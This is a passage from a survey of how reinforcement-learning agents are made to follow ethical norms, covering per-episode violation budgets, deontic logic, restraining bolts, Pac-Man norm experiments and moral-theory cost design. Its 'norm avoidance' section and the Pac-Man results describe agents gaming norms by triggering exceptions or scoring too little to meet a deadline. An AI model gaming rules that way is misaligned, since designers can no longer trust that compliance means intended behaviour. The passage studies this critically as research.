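Vamplew and colleagues also objected on safety grounds. Silver and colleagues had described an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects and might eventually build a corporation to gather them. Vamplew and colleagues compared this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

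Each side considers its own approach the more general. Silver and colleagues say that solutions to specialised problems, such as multi-objective ones, don't usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is just a list of rewards with one entry. In a forum post about the dispute, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley say that Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

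A single number can represent a cap on every episode if the reward may depend on what has already happened. The agents that Silver and colleagues describe choose actions using their whole history, so a theorem about Markovian rewards doesn't refute their argument. In one method that Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain, a program outside the agent adds up each objective during the episode and gives the agent a single reward at the end, based on the totals. The agent then has little to learn from during the episode. Silver and colleagues themselves say that, for long streams of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible".

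An average limit is harder to express as a single reward. Even if the reward depends on the whole history, the coin toss still scores halfway between A and C. So the per-episode limit is the one that a single reward can express, even though it looks more demanding.

### Keeping count during the episode

An agent with a cap on violations needs to know how many more it is allowed. A robot that hasn't bumped into anyone can risk a narrow passage, but after two collisions it should go round. Because the right action in the same place depends on earlier violations, designers add a running count of them to the state.

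Sootla and colleagues' method, Sauté RL, does this for a single limit:

1. The episode starts with a safety budget, such as two violations.
2. Each violation reduces the budget, and the agent observes how much is left.
3. The agent receives its normal reward as long as the budget is not negative.
4. Once the budget is negative, a large penalty replaces the normal reward at every step.

Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy stays within the budget with probability one, if any policy can. In practice, the penalty has to be finite. On a simulated task of swinging a pendulum upright, the method kept every test episode within budget with three learning algorithms, while agents trained with average limits sometimes exceeded it. In a harder navigation environment, a few episodes still exceeded the budget. Larger penalties helped up to a point, but penalties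 of 10,000 or more brought back some violations, which they attribute to numerical problems.

When Sootla and colleagues changed a trained agent's budget from 60 to 40 or 80, it also performed similarly to agents trained specifically for those budgets. People could therefore revise a limit without retraining the agent. However, the method doesn't prevent violations during training, and the researchers did not test it with several limits at once. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a growing family of such methods and results on how computationally hard it is to guarantee a limit at every step.

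### The Craftax experiments

Singh and colleagues tested whether the choice of criterion affects ethical behaviour in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They added three dilemmas in which the unethical action was meant to earn more points:

| Dilemma | Temptation | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No Killing | Cows, bats and snails are easy food | Killing one of them |
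| Sustainability | Wood is valuable | Each unit of wood after the first eight in an episode |
| Proportional Force | Killing monsters clears the area | Killing a monster more than five tiles away |

They compared four training methods:

- **Penalties.** Each violation costs ten points. In some versions the game also ends, either at the first violation or at the fourth.
- **Weighted sum.** They tried five weights on the ethical score, from 0.1 to 10.
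- **Lagrangian.** They set average limits of between 0.5 and 4 violations per episode.
- **Per-episode utility.** The agent maximises E[u(G)], with a budget of violations for each episode.

For an episode with return R and v violations, the utility with a budget of k is σ(12(k + 0.5 − v))·R − v. The function σ is close to 1 while the agent is within its budget and close to 0 when the agent is over it. With a budget of one and a return of 34, the utility is 34.0 with no violations, 32.9 with one and −1.9 with two. Singh and colleagues call this utility non-compensatory, because a high return can't make up for exceeding the budget. Because v is subtracted, further violations still lower the utility once the agent is over budget. A stricter version has no budget and subtracts ten points per violation.

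At each step, the agent observes its running totals and receives the change in utility since the previous step, so it doesn't have to wait until the end of the episode for its score. Without discounting, these changes add up exactly to the utility of the whole episode. The discount factor of 0.99 made the sum inexact and lowered the return on No Killing by about three points.

After training, Singh and colleagues ran all the agents without penalties or early endings and counted every violation. Judged by average return and average violations, the four methods lay on the same trade-off curve. They differed in how they spread violations across episodes. These are the results for three No Killing agents with similar returns, each based on about 2,400 episodes:

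| Agent | Average return | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted-sum agent looks much worse partly because its penalty was weaker, not only because it was trained on an average. It earned about a point more than the per-episode agent and had nearly twice the overall violation rate. A stricter weight brought the worst tenth down to 1.18, with a return of 32.9. The Lagrangian agent is the better comparison, and its gap from the per-episode agent is small. It exceeded the limit in roughly 31 episodes, and the per-episode agent did so in roughly 10.

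Singh and colleagues tested whether the per-episode agent did better only because it could observe its running totals. They gave the same information to agents trained on a weighted sum. One of these had a return of 32.5 and averaged 1.12 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, much like the ordinary weighted-sum agent with a similar return, so the extra information alone did not reproduce the result.

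Larger budgets brought no benefit on No Killing. When the budget rose from one to two and then four, the average return fell from 34.2 to 34.0 and then 33.2, while violations in the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the incentive to kill comes from the first kill.

The gap was much wider on Sustainability. At a return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent had more than one violation in 10 per cent of episodes, against 55 per cent for the Lagrangian agent. In the worst tenth of episodes, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations and the Lagrangian agent 3.73. The per-episode agent's two figures appear to conflict, because if a tenth of episodes have at least two violations, the worst tenth should average at least two. They are compatible only if they are averages over training runs and one run produced most of the breaches. One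 Sustainability run did collapse. The test was also weaker because an extra unit of wood was worth about 1.1 points and the utility subtracted 1 point for it, so the agent had little reason to use its budget. Even so, it exceeded the budget in some episodes.

Proportional Force turned out not to be a dilemma, since even an agent with no ethical training almost never attacked from a distance. But it exposed a problem with fitting a utility to data. Singh and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce their rule from pairs of episodes ranked by that rule. On No Killing, the fitted utility did about as well as the strict version of the stated one, with returns of 31.1 and 30.9 respectively. On Proportional Force, no episode in the data contained more than one violation, and at high returns the network rated episodes with three violations above episodes with one. The resulting agent lost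 about 1.5 points of return and was no safer. If designers can state the rule, fitting a network to it seems to add risk and no benefit.

The per-episode budget did not clearly lower return more than the Lagrangian method did. With a budget of one, the agent earned 2.9 points less than an agent with no ethical training, and the Lagrangian agent earned 2.7 less. In the delivery example, the cap reduced return by a fifth, so this result depends on the environment. The estimates are also too uncertain to rule out a difference of a point or more, because each setting had only three training runs, all in one game. Singh and colleagues left a comparison with a Sauté-style hard budget for future work.

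### Expressing a limit and keeping to it

Supporters of the sufficiency view can fairly say that reinforcement learning already has the tools to express a limit on every episode, since Singh and colleagues took both of their main devices, the running totals and the step-by-step utility, from earlier work. But standard constrained algorithms limit average violations, and standard multi-objective algorithms often optimize a weighted sum. The "appropriate application" that Vishwanath and colleagues call for must therefore include deciding, for each duty, whether a good episode may offset a bad one.

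An agent may also exceed a limit that its designers expressed correctly. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The worst tenth of episodes had average costs of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Limiting the average rather than every episode explains only part of this, because eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task exceeded the budget even on average. The ninth averaged 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

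Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint, including a Sauté-style budget in the state. As they tightened each one, the agent's return fell towards zero before the worst episodes came within budget. Results were better on four simulated running and hopping tasks with a speed limit. One method brought the worst tenth of episodes within budget in every training run on three of them. In a smaller comparison, lowering an ordinary average limit also worked.

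They suggest that an agent can control its worst episodes only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. On one navigation task, only 7 per cent of episodes were both. When such episodes are this rare, changing the surroundings may help more than changing the specification. In a test with a single training run per setting, reducing the number of hazards from eight to one cut the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes from 177 to 41 with almost no loss of return, although 41 was still over the budget.

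## Rules with exceptions, conflicts and duties that follow a violation

Most of the duties in these experiments were bans that always applied, but real norms usually apply only under certain conditions. They have exceptions, depend on definitions and sometimes conflict, and some concern what to do after someone has broken another norm. To cover much of ethics, constrained and multi-objective methods have to handle this structure as well as scores and limits.

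### What norms are made of

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* takes an example from traffic law. Drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right at one if it is safe. The ban is a conditional duty, because it applies only while the light is red, and the permission is an exception to it. People fill in some unstated rules here without noticing, but an automated car needs them spelled out. To connect the permission to the ban, it needs a "counts as" rule, under which turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs a rule about safety, for example that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

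Other norms have deadlines. You may have to keep doing something until a certain point, like wearing a seat belt until the car stops, or do something by a certain time, like paying a bill by Friday.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is a tool for reasoning about such norms. Some versions are "defeasible", meaning their rules can be overridden, like the default rules of Dargasz's agent.

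In J. W. Forrester's classic "gentle murder" puzzle, from 1984, you ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. The duty to be gentle is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when someone violates another duty. Similarly, a parcel robot shouldn't knock anyone over, but if it does, it should stop and call for help. A specification that describes only perfect behaviour cannot include this second duty, because it applies only after the robot has knocked someone over.

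### Describing compliant behaviour

In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) asked whether existing safe reinforcement learning tools can teach an agent to follow norms. Their answer is "affirmative, albeit with qualifications".

Many of those tools, including shields, use linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with a few expressions about time, such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". A formula is true or false of a whole path, the sequence of states an agent passes through. For example, "always, if the light is red, the car is stationary" is false of a drive if the car moves even once while the light is red.

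Researchers had disagreed about whether temporal logic can represent norms. Neufeld and colleagues show that the answer depends on what "represent" means. They prove that no formula can itself be an obligation. Suppose a formula F meant "the car ought to stop" and was true of exactly the paths that comply with this duty. Then "not F" would mean "the car need not stop", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every path complies with it, and "not F" must be true of every path. But F is true of at least one path, as long as the car can stop. Both F and "not F" would be true of that path, which is a contradiction.

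The obvious translation of "the car ought to stop" as "the car always stops" fails because it would turn the permission "the car need not stop" into the prediction "at some point the car does not stop".

A formula can, however, describe the paths on which nobody breaks the norm, which is enough for a shield. Exceptions go into the condition, as in "always, if the light is red and the car is not making a safe right turn, the car is stationary". Writing out every exception by hand is tedious when there are many norms, so Neufeld and colleagues automated it. Their algorithm uses a theorem prover for a defeasible deontic logic to work out what is obligatory under every possible combination of facts about a state. If something is obligatory but not the case, the algorithm adds that combination to a list of bad states. The finished formula forbids the agent from ever entering a state on the list.

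The algorithm has to run only once, before training, but each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. The small game in the case study has 29 facts, which makes more than 500 million combinations.

In that game, a merchant crosses a forest, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, where the merchant can fight, negotiate by handing over its goods, or try to escape. One set of norms requires the merchant to be environmentally friendly. Picking up wood counts as deforestation, which counts as unfriendly to the environment, with an exception for a merchant that has no wood yet. The algorithm turned these norms into a formula that lets the merchant take only one piece of wood, so temporal logic can handle definitions and exceptions.

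Norms about actions are harder to express because the formulas refer only to states. When Neufeld and colleagues extended the ban to felling trees, they had to describe felling as being at a tree and then, one step later, being at a piece of wood. A merchant also fits this description when it walks from a tree to a neighbouring square where wood is already lying. If the merchant is carrying wood, the formula forbids this step even though it involves no felling.

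### Full and weak compliance

Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another duty has been violated, are a deeper problem. For example, an agent may be forbidden to kill but required to kill gently if it does. One option is to write a formula that requires full compliance, so that a path is acceptable only if the agent violates nothing. The duty to be gentle never applies to an agent that doesn't kill, and Neufeld and colleagues prove that deleting this duty would leave the formula's meaning unchanged. If the agent does kill, the formula is false whether the killing is gentle or cruel, so it can't be used to rank one above the other.

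The other option is weak compliance, which also accepts a path if the agent makes up for each violation by fulfilling the duty that follows it. The ban on killing then usually makes no difference, because a path with a gentle killing is as acceptable as a path with none. This may suit a law under which compensation settles the matter. But, as Neufeld and colleagues put it, the duty to kill gently "should not give us license to murder".

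They show both failures with a pacifist merchant, which should stay out of dangerous areas and should negotiate if it is in one. It can't leave home without crossing one dangerous area. Later it can either cross another for a more profitable route or go around.

| Specification | What the merchant does |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | Never leaves home |
| Weak compliance | Crosses both dangerous areas |
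| Normative supervisor | Crosses the unavoidable area, hands over its goods, and goes around the other |

Neufeld and colleagues worked out the best path under each formula by hand, because the shielding tool they wanted to use was still under development. So the top two rows show what the formulas allow, and no agent learned that behaviour.

The normative supervisor, an earlier method, is a separate program that runs alongside the agent. At each step it translates the situation into a list of facts, and a theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid. Like a pre-shield, the supervisor lets the agent choose only among the remaining actions. If every action breaks some norm, it scores them by how much they violate the norms and allows only the least bad. It can handle the dangerous area because it works out what the merchant should do at each step, regardless of what went wrong earlier.

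Running a theorem prover at every step is slow, and a supervisor that judges only the current step can let the agent reach a state where all its options are bad. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* moves the supervisor into training instead. The agent is penalized whenever the prover finds that its action was forbidden, so it can learn to avoid such states in advance. The prover must still run throughout training, and this version does not cover norms with deadlines.

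### One penalty for each norm

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) offers a remedy that doesn't need the prover. A restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, is a set of temporal formulas, each with a reward attached. Each formula has an automaton, a simple machine that tracks, step by step, whether the formula has come true. The agent observes the state of every automaton along with its surroundings, so ordinary reinforcement learning works even if a norm depends on the past, much as a running count of violations lets an agent stay within a budget.

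The original design, by De Giacomo and colleagues, rewards the agent for satisfying a formula. This causes a problem with conditional norms such as "if you are at a tree, don't cut it down". The agent complies with that norm at every step it spends away from trees, so it can collect extra reward by taking longer than it needs to.

Neufeld and colleagues describe a merchant that earns 50 points for each resource it gathers and 100 for each one it sells. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for compliance must exceed 103 per step for the merchant to leave a tree alone. But if the reward exceeds 60, the merchant does better by staying among the bandits and failing to escape for as long as the game allows, so no single reward prevents both behaviours.

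So they reversed the design. In a normative restraining bolt, each formula describes a violation and carries a penalty, and the agent gets no reward for complying.

Separate penalties solve the problem of the pacifist merchant. Suppose the merchant loses 20 points for entering a dangerous area and another 10 for failing to negotiate there, and that negotiating means giving up goods worth 6. A route through the area would earn an extra 8. The merchant stays out if it can, because the extra 8 is less than the 26 or more it would lose. If it has to go in, it negotiates, because negotiating leaves it at −26 and fighting at −30.

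A single penalty of 30 for breaking any of the rules would not have this effect. The merchant would already lose 30 by entering and would lose another 6 by handing over its goods, so it would fight.

The penalties have to suit the circumstances, though. If the goods were worth 12, negotiating would leave the merchant at −32, so it would fight. If the route through the danger earned an extra 30, the merchant would choose that route.

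In the real experiment, Neufeld and colleagues chose the penalties by trial and error: 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to negotiate. The trained merchant negotiated in the dangerous area it had to cross and stayed out of the other one. The main duty, to stay out of dangerous areas, has by far the smaller penalty, probably because entering also brings an expected loss of goods. As with the weights in ethical embedding, the sizes of the penalties do not show which duty matters more.

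An automaton has to reset after each violation. Otherwise the merchant would receive no further penalty for entering another dangerous area after the first. For exceptions, the designer adds a reward that cancels the penalty. The merchant loses 100 points for cutting down a tree but gets them back if it is carrying no wood at the time. As expected, it cut down one tree. With a penalty of 50 for failing to reach the market by sunset, it took a shorter and less profitable route.

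This is good evidence that existing methods can do much of what machine ethics needs. The agent that learned a contrary-to-duty obligation used simple Q-learning and an ordinary numerical reward. The earlier attempt to express all the norms as one true-or-false formula had failed.

Setting penalties by trial and error becomes hard when there are many norms and some outrank others. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective and calculates the penalties that enforce a given ranking, using the convex hull as ethical embedding does. For two norms in a small environment, the calculation could use 256 gigabytes of memory.

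### Six sets of norms for Pac-Man

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, combined restraining bolts with neural networks, which can handle much larger environments. Their test was Pac-Man in a small maze with two ghosts, one blue and one orange. They built six sets of norms from four components:

- **Vegan:** never eat a ghost.
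- **Permission:** eating the blue ghost is allowed. Together with the vegan norm, this makes Pac-Man "vegetarian".
- **Hungry:** eat a ghost before your score reaches 100.
- **Pause:** if you eat a ghost, stand still for a turn.

The hungry norm has a deadline. It conflicts with the vegan norm and takes priority over it. The pause is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning a duty that applies after another norm has been violated. The researchers used two standard algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and averaged each result over 20 separately trained agents that played 10,000 games each.

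| Norms | Algorithm | Games won | Score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 84% | 1,490 | vegan 3.71, hungry 0.65 |
| Vegan | DQN | 93% | 869 | 0.009 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 90% | 1,214 | 0.05 |
| Hungry | PPO | 83% | 1,441 | 0.06 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 82% | 909 | hungry 0.04, vegan 1.03 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 18% | 44 | hungry 0.41, vegan 0.09 |
| Hungry and vegetarian | DQN | 89% | 1,223 | hungry 0.17, vegetarian 0.21 |
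| Hungry, vegan and pause | PPO | 90% | 1,030 | hungry 0.03, vegan 1.10, pause 0.003 |

The vegan agent's score is low mostly because it avoids eating ghosts. The highest possible score is 1,795, but 800 of those points come from eating each ghost twice, so a perfect player that ate none would get 995. The agent got 869 and ate fewer than one ghost per hundred games.

PPO also handled the conflict well. The best that Pac-Man can do is to eat one ghost, as the higher-ranked norm requires, and then leave the ghosts alone. The agent ate an average of 1.03 and missed the deadline in only 4 per cent of games. It also almost always paused when required, but this was an easy test of a contrary-to-duty obligation because Pac-Man loses only one point by standing still for a turn, whereas the merchant had to give up everything it carried.

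DQN failed badly on the same conflict. It missed the deadline in 41 per cent of games, yet it ate so few ghosts that it broke neither norm in at least half of all games. In those games its score must have stayed below 100, so the deadline never arrived. An agent can therefore avoid breaking either norm by losing early or scoring too little.

Violation counts can also mislead in the other direction, when an agent avoids something it is allowed to do. Under the vegetarian rule, PPO had only 0.02 violations per game, fewer than DQN. But it ate the permitted blue ghost 0.7 times per game, against 1.9 times for DQN, and scored 250 points less. Neufeld and colleagues think that PPO had trouble distinguishing the ghosts. It had learned a broader ban than the one they wrote, which its violation count couldn't reveal because ignoring a permission isn't a violation.

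A computer search chose the penalties by trying 100 combinations for each set of norms and training five agents on each. Since the longest training runs took about five hours on one processor core, a search could take around 2,500 core-hours. The penalty it found for the vegan norm was 1,637 points, about eight times what Pac-Man earns by eating a ghost. The search did not always find the best values. For the hungry vegetarian, an alternative set of penalties reduced DQN's missed deadlines from 17 to 8 per cent of games and its other violations from 0.21 to 0.05, and lowered its score by only 41 points.

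All these agents received a list of 83 features, such as the ghosts' positions. When Neufeld and colleagues trained DQN on images of the screen instead, it learned the vegan, vegetarian and hungry norms one at a time, but with more violations of the vegetarian norm than before. Training on sets that combined the hungry norm with others did not produce agents that played well. They attribute this to the delay between passing up a ghost and incurring the penalty, which makes the penalty hard to learn from when eating a ghost is also penalised.

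Even then, the system relied on ready-made labels for morally relevant events, as Dargasz's did. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to recognise these events itself, and that its mistakes would cause undeserved penalties and missed violations.

### The car that stays in the garage

Earlier versions of the method resolved conflicts by a strict ranking of norms, which Neufeld and colleagues now think is a mistake in a risky environment. Suppose a self-driving car's highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so a strict ranking favours staying in the garage, where there is no risk, however small the risk of driving is. The simulated car of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoided this problem only because it could reach its destination without any collisions.

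Neufeld and colleagues therefore softened the ranking they used to choose among trained agents. Each agent gets a mark from 0 to 1 on each norm, where 1 means no violations, and another for its share of the highest possible score. To give higher-ranked norms more weight, they multiply the mark by b for a norm on the lowest rank, by b² for one on the next rank up, and so on, then add the results to the mark for the score. They used b = 10; a very large b would reproduce the strict ranking, and b = 1 would give every norm the same weight as the score.

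They tested the effect on the hungry vegetarian, with the hungry norm ranked higher. As b increased, the best available agent met the deadline slightly more often but ate the forbidden ghost much more often. They conclude that a softer ranking gives better behaviour overall, which seems right in this case.

It is less clear that this solves the problem of the car. Suppose avoiding collisions is its only norm and a trip can involve at most one collision. A parked car gets a total of b, and a car that completes its trip with a collision risk of p gets b(1 − p) + 1 on average. Driving scores higher whenever p is below 1/b. With a b of 10, the car would set out even with a 9 per cent chance of crashing. To keep it parked unless the risk is below one in a million, b would have to be a million.

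So b is an exchange rate between collisions and trips, and the softened ranking is a weighted sum. The garage argument counts against strict rankings, but anyone who accepts it has to decide how much risk a trip is worth.

### Checking what a reward commits an agent to

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) prefer to state an obligation explicitly rather than adjust rewards until the agent meets it. In their example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in a wind that pushes it off course on 30 per cent of its moves. The reward favours the shortest route, which passes over a children's playground. The designers want the drone to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75 per cent.

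In their deontic logic, an agent ought to bring something about if every policy that is optimal for its reward ensures it. The drone therefore has no duty to avoid the playground, because its optimal policy flies over it. Designers can use this definition to check whether the reward they wrote implies the duty they intended, though it seems perverse as an account of morality. The program checked obligations in about 25 seconds on a model with 50,000 states.

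If the check fails, another algorithm adjusts the policy without changing the reward. While the chance of avoiding the playground is under 75 per cent, it changes the policy in whatever way raises that chance fastest. Otherwise it changes the policy to earn more reward. The drone's expected reward fell from 142 to almost 120. A variant that pursued both aims at once made avoidance nearly certain, with an expected reward of just under 110. Losing about ten more points seems worthwhile to keep biohazardous material away from children on almost all flights instead of three in four. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that in practice the threshold should come from a risk analysis.

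They also tried a norm with an exception, which lets the drone cross the playground if it visits a checkpoint for inspection. The policy that visited the checkpoint earned less than 40. The drone chose its moves based only on its current position, so it could not switch to the shorter route after passing inspection. An automaton that recorded the inspection, as in a restraining bolt, would solve this problem.

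In their example of a contrary-to-duty obligation, the drone ought to go to the checkpoint, but if the wind blows it towards the playground, it ought to return to the start and try again. The researchers moved the drone off course and checked whether its best policy would take it back. Reinforcement learning handles such duties naturally because a policy specifies an action for every state, including those the agent reaches by mistake. But returning to the start is also the best way for this drone to earn its reward. The gentle murder case is harder because the killer may have nothing to gain by being gentle.

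In another experiment, they used a shield to keep an agent from collecting forbidden coins in 24 random grid worlds while it learned to maximise its reward. The agent never broke the rule during training, but it had not learned to follow the rule by itself. With the shield removed, its policy would have complied less than 20 per cent of the time on average.

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) look for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet an obligation. Their example is a home-care robot rewarded for doing its tasks quickly. People expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas argue that a reward balancing speed against these considerations is easy to get wrong, so it is better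 to state the norms in logic and keep them separate from the task.

Makarova and Abbas's algorithm starts with a policy that complies and changes one action at a time, accepting a change only if the new policy still complies and has a higher value. It always stops at a policy that no single change can improve, but a much better one may exist. In an example with six states, it stopped at a value of 26 when the best compliant policy had a value of 79. Random exploration helped, though on a harder norm it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. They have not yet addressed conflicts between norms.

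### Complying by avoiding the norm

All of these methods begin with norms already written in a formal language. Alcaraz (2026), in the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, tries to build the whole pipeline from norms to agent. Pinocchio is the learning agent, which does whatever earns reward, and Jiminy Cricket is a panel of advisers representing different stakeholders. In each situation, the advisers exchange arguments about whether a norm applies, including exceptions and reasons to set an exception aside. Their verdict determines whether the agent has violated the norm, and the agent learns from it. Another program extracts exceptions from data about how people behave, so that designers don't have to think of them all.

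Alcaraz built this system to address shortcomings in three earlier approaches. The original Jiminy design needs heavy computation and cannot handle uncertainty. Another framework turned moral judgements into scores that an agent could trade off against its task, which Alcaraz considers acceptable for ethics but not for norms meant to be binding. The approach that uses the normative supervisor in training takes the norms and their thresholds as given.

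That approach is also prone to what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms as other agents game a reward. Exceptions make this possible because an agent may be able to bring about the condition that exempts it from a norm. For example, a driver who may turn right at a red light can get past the light without breaking the rule by turning right, making a U-turn and turning right again.

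Alcaraz doubts that designers can avoid such problems simply by writing better norms, because conceptual flaws have gone unnoticed many times in the history of computing. The hungry norm in the Pac-Man experiments supports this view. It is a single sentence, yet an agent could comply with it without eating a ghost, by never scoring 100 points.

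## Turning moral theories into objectives and constraints

Designers can look to moral theories for guidance when they choose norms, rank them and decide on exceptions. *Bounded Morality* (2026) includes a table matching theories to mathematical forms. Act utilitarianism, which judges an action by the total welfare it produces, becomes a discounted sum of utilities over time. Deontology, the ethics of duties, becomes a set of hard constraints on what the agent may do. The paper presents these matches as caricatures, and a designer who starts from either one still has many decisions to make.

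### Utilitarianism

A utilitarian agent's reward is the welfare that others gain or lose at each step, so the designer has to decide whose welfare counts. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) adds a "moral community" to a planning agent to specify this. If a parcel robot's community contains only its customers, jostling a pedestrian doesn't lower the robot's reward.

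The designer also has to decide how much utility to assign to each level of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that twice as much welfare needn't count for twice as much utility. Utility can be any increasing function of welfare, and its shape determines how the agent treats risk. In one of the entry's examples, a government can reduce either air pollution, which adds six months to the average life, or fatal traffic accidents, which adds three. An agent that maximises expected years of life will reduce pollution, but people who particularly fear an early death may prefer safer roads. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that we should judge effects on people by their own attitudes to risk, so each member of the community might need a separate utility curve.

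The usual way to combine people's welfare is to add it up. The economist John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism from expected utility theory, impartiality, and the principle that an option is better if it is better for each person. His result covers only a fixed population. If a policy affects how many people will exist, the designer has to choose between, for example, ten people with a welfare of 5 each and twenty with a welfare of 3 each. The second option has a higher total (60 rather than 50) but a lower average.

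A discount factor chosen to make a parcel robot hurry also reduces the weight given to the welfare of people who live later, so it can settle a moral question by accident. At 0.99 per year, one life saved now counts as much as about 152 lives saved in 500 years. At 0.99 per step, with one step per day, an injury a year from now counts for less than 3 per cent of an injury today. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, note that the choice of discounting affects how much moral priority the present has over the future, and that different theories may call for different discount functions. Their experiments use short episodes with no discounting.

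### My violations and everyone's violations

Suppose someone will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, uses this case to explain a distinction by the philosopher Robert Nozick. A "utilitarianism of rights" aims to minimise the total number of rights violations, so it requires you to kill. If rights are instead side constraints, they limit what you yourself may do, and you must not kill even to prevent more killing.

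In constrained reinforcement learning, the cost can count violations by anyone or only the agent's own. Suppose a parcel robot can jostle one pedestrian and thereby stop two other robots from jostling one each. If the cost counts everyone's violations, it is 1 if the robot jostles and 2 if it holds back. If the cost counts only the robot's own violations, it is 1 if the robot jostles and 0 if it holds back. The algorithm and the limit can be the same in both cases. This choice is easy to overlook because the two costs are always equal in a simulator where only one agent can do anything wrong.

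Counting only the robot's own violations still does not quite produce a side constraint. Some philosophers think it can be wrong to break a promise today even to avoid breaking two of your own tomorrow. Adding up violations over an episode favours breaking the promise today. A program that checks only whether the present action violates a norm would forbid that. The normative supervisor's short-sightedness was a weakness in the pacifist merchant's world, but this theory requires it.

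Many deontological theories also treat causing harm as worse than allowing it. Ecoffet and Lehman express this in numbers for a small grid world based on the trolley problem:

| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, so that the trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Divert it towards one person | −1 | −1 |
| Divert it towards two people (second version) | −2 | −1 |
| Push a large man in front of it (second version) | −1 | −4 |

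The utilitarian scores count everyone harmed, while the deontological scores count only harm that the agent causes, so someone has to decide which harms those are. This is easy in a grid where the agent can stand still. A car travelling at speed has no equivalent option, because it can hit someone even if it keeps going straight.

The score of −4 for pushing the man reflects the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. Pushing the man uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas diverting the trolley would work just as well if nobody were on the other track. A cost function that depends only on states and actions doesn't capture why the agent acted. Ecoffet and Lehman can represent the difference with a number because they know in advance which action uses a person as a means.

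A more general method might be to rerun the agent's plan in a simulator without the victim. If the plan no longer works, the victim was part of the means. But a case in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) shows that the designer would have to define this test carefully. A pilot bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. He says he didn't intend to harm innocent people, because the plan would have worked equally well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. The test therefore has to check whether the plan needed these people to be harmed, regardless of whether it needed them to be innocent.

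### Can every theory be about maximising?

The debate about "consequentialising" suggests that deontological constraints are less clearly different from rewards than they might seem. To consequentialise a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes on which the acts with the best outcomes are exactly the acts that are right under the theory. Brown quotes a recipe by the philosopher James Dreier, which is to take whatever is relevant about an act according to the theory and include it in the consequences. If breaking promises is wrong, a broken promise is a bad consequence, and if it is absolutely wrong, no amount of any other good can make up for it.

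The recipe needs an addition to produce side constraints. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so under an impartial ranking Abe should break his. Consequentialisers usually respond by giving each agent a separate ranking. They say Abe should rank the outcome in which he keeps his promise higher because he has a special responsibility for his own promises. Douglas Portmore defends a theory of this kind, in which an act's moral status depends on the agent's reasons for preferring its outcome.

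Brown argues that some theories still can't be consequentialised. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximise, and thinks separate rankings are incompatible with this view. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* disputes this, arguing that side constraints are compatible with a good that is the same for everyone.

The dispute matters little to the designer of a single robot, since two robots can have different rewards. It matters more when a company trains a fleet of robots on one shared cost. Each robot then tries to minimise violations by the whole fleet, so it may jostle a pedestrian to stop two other robots from doing the same.

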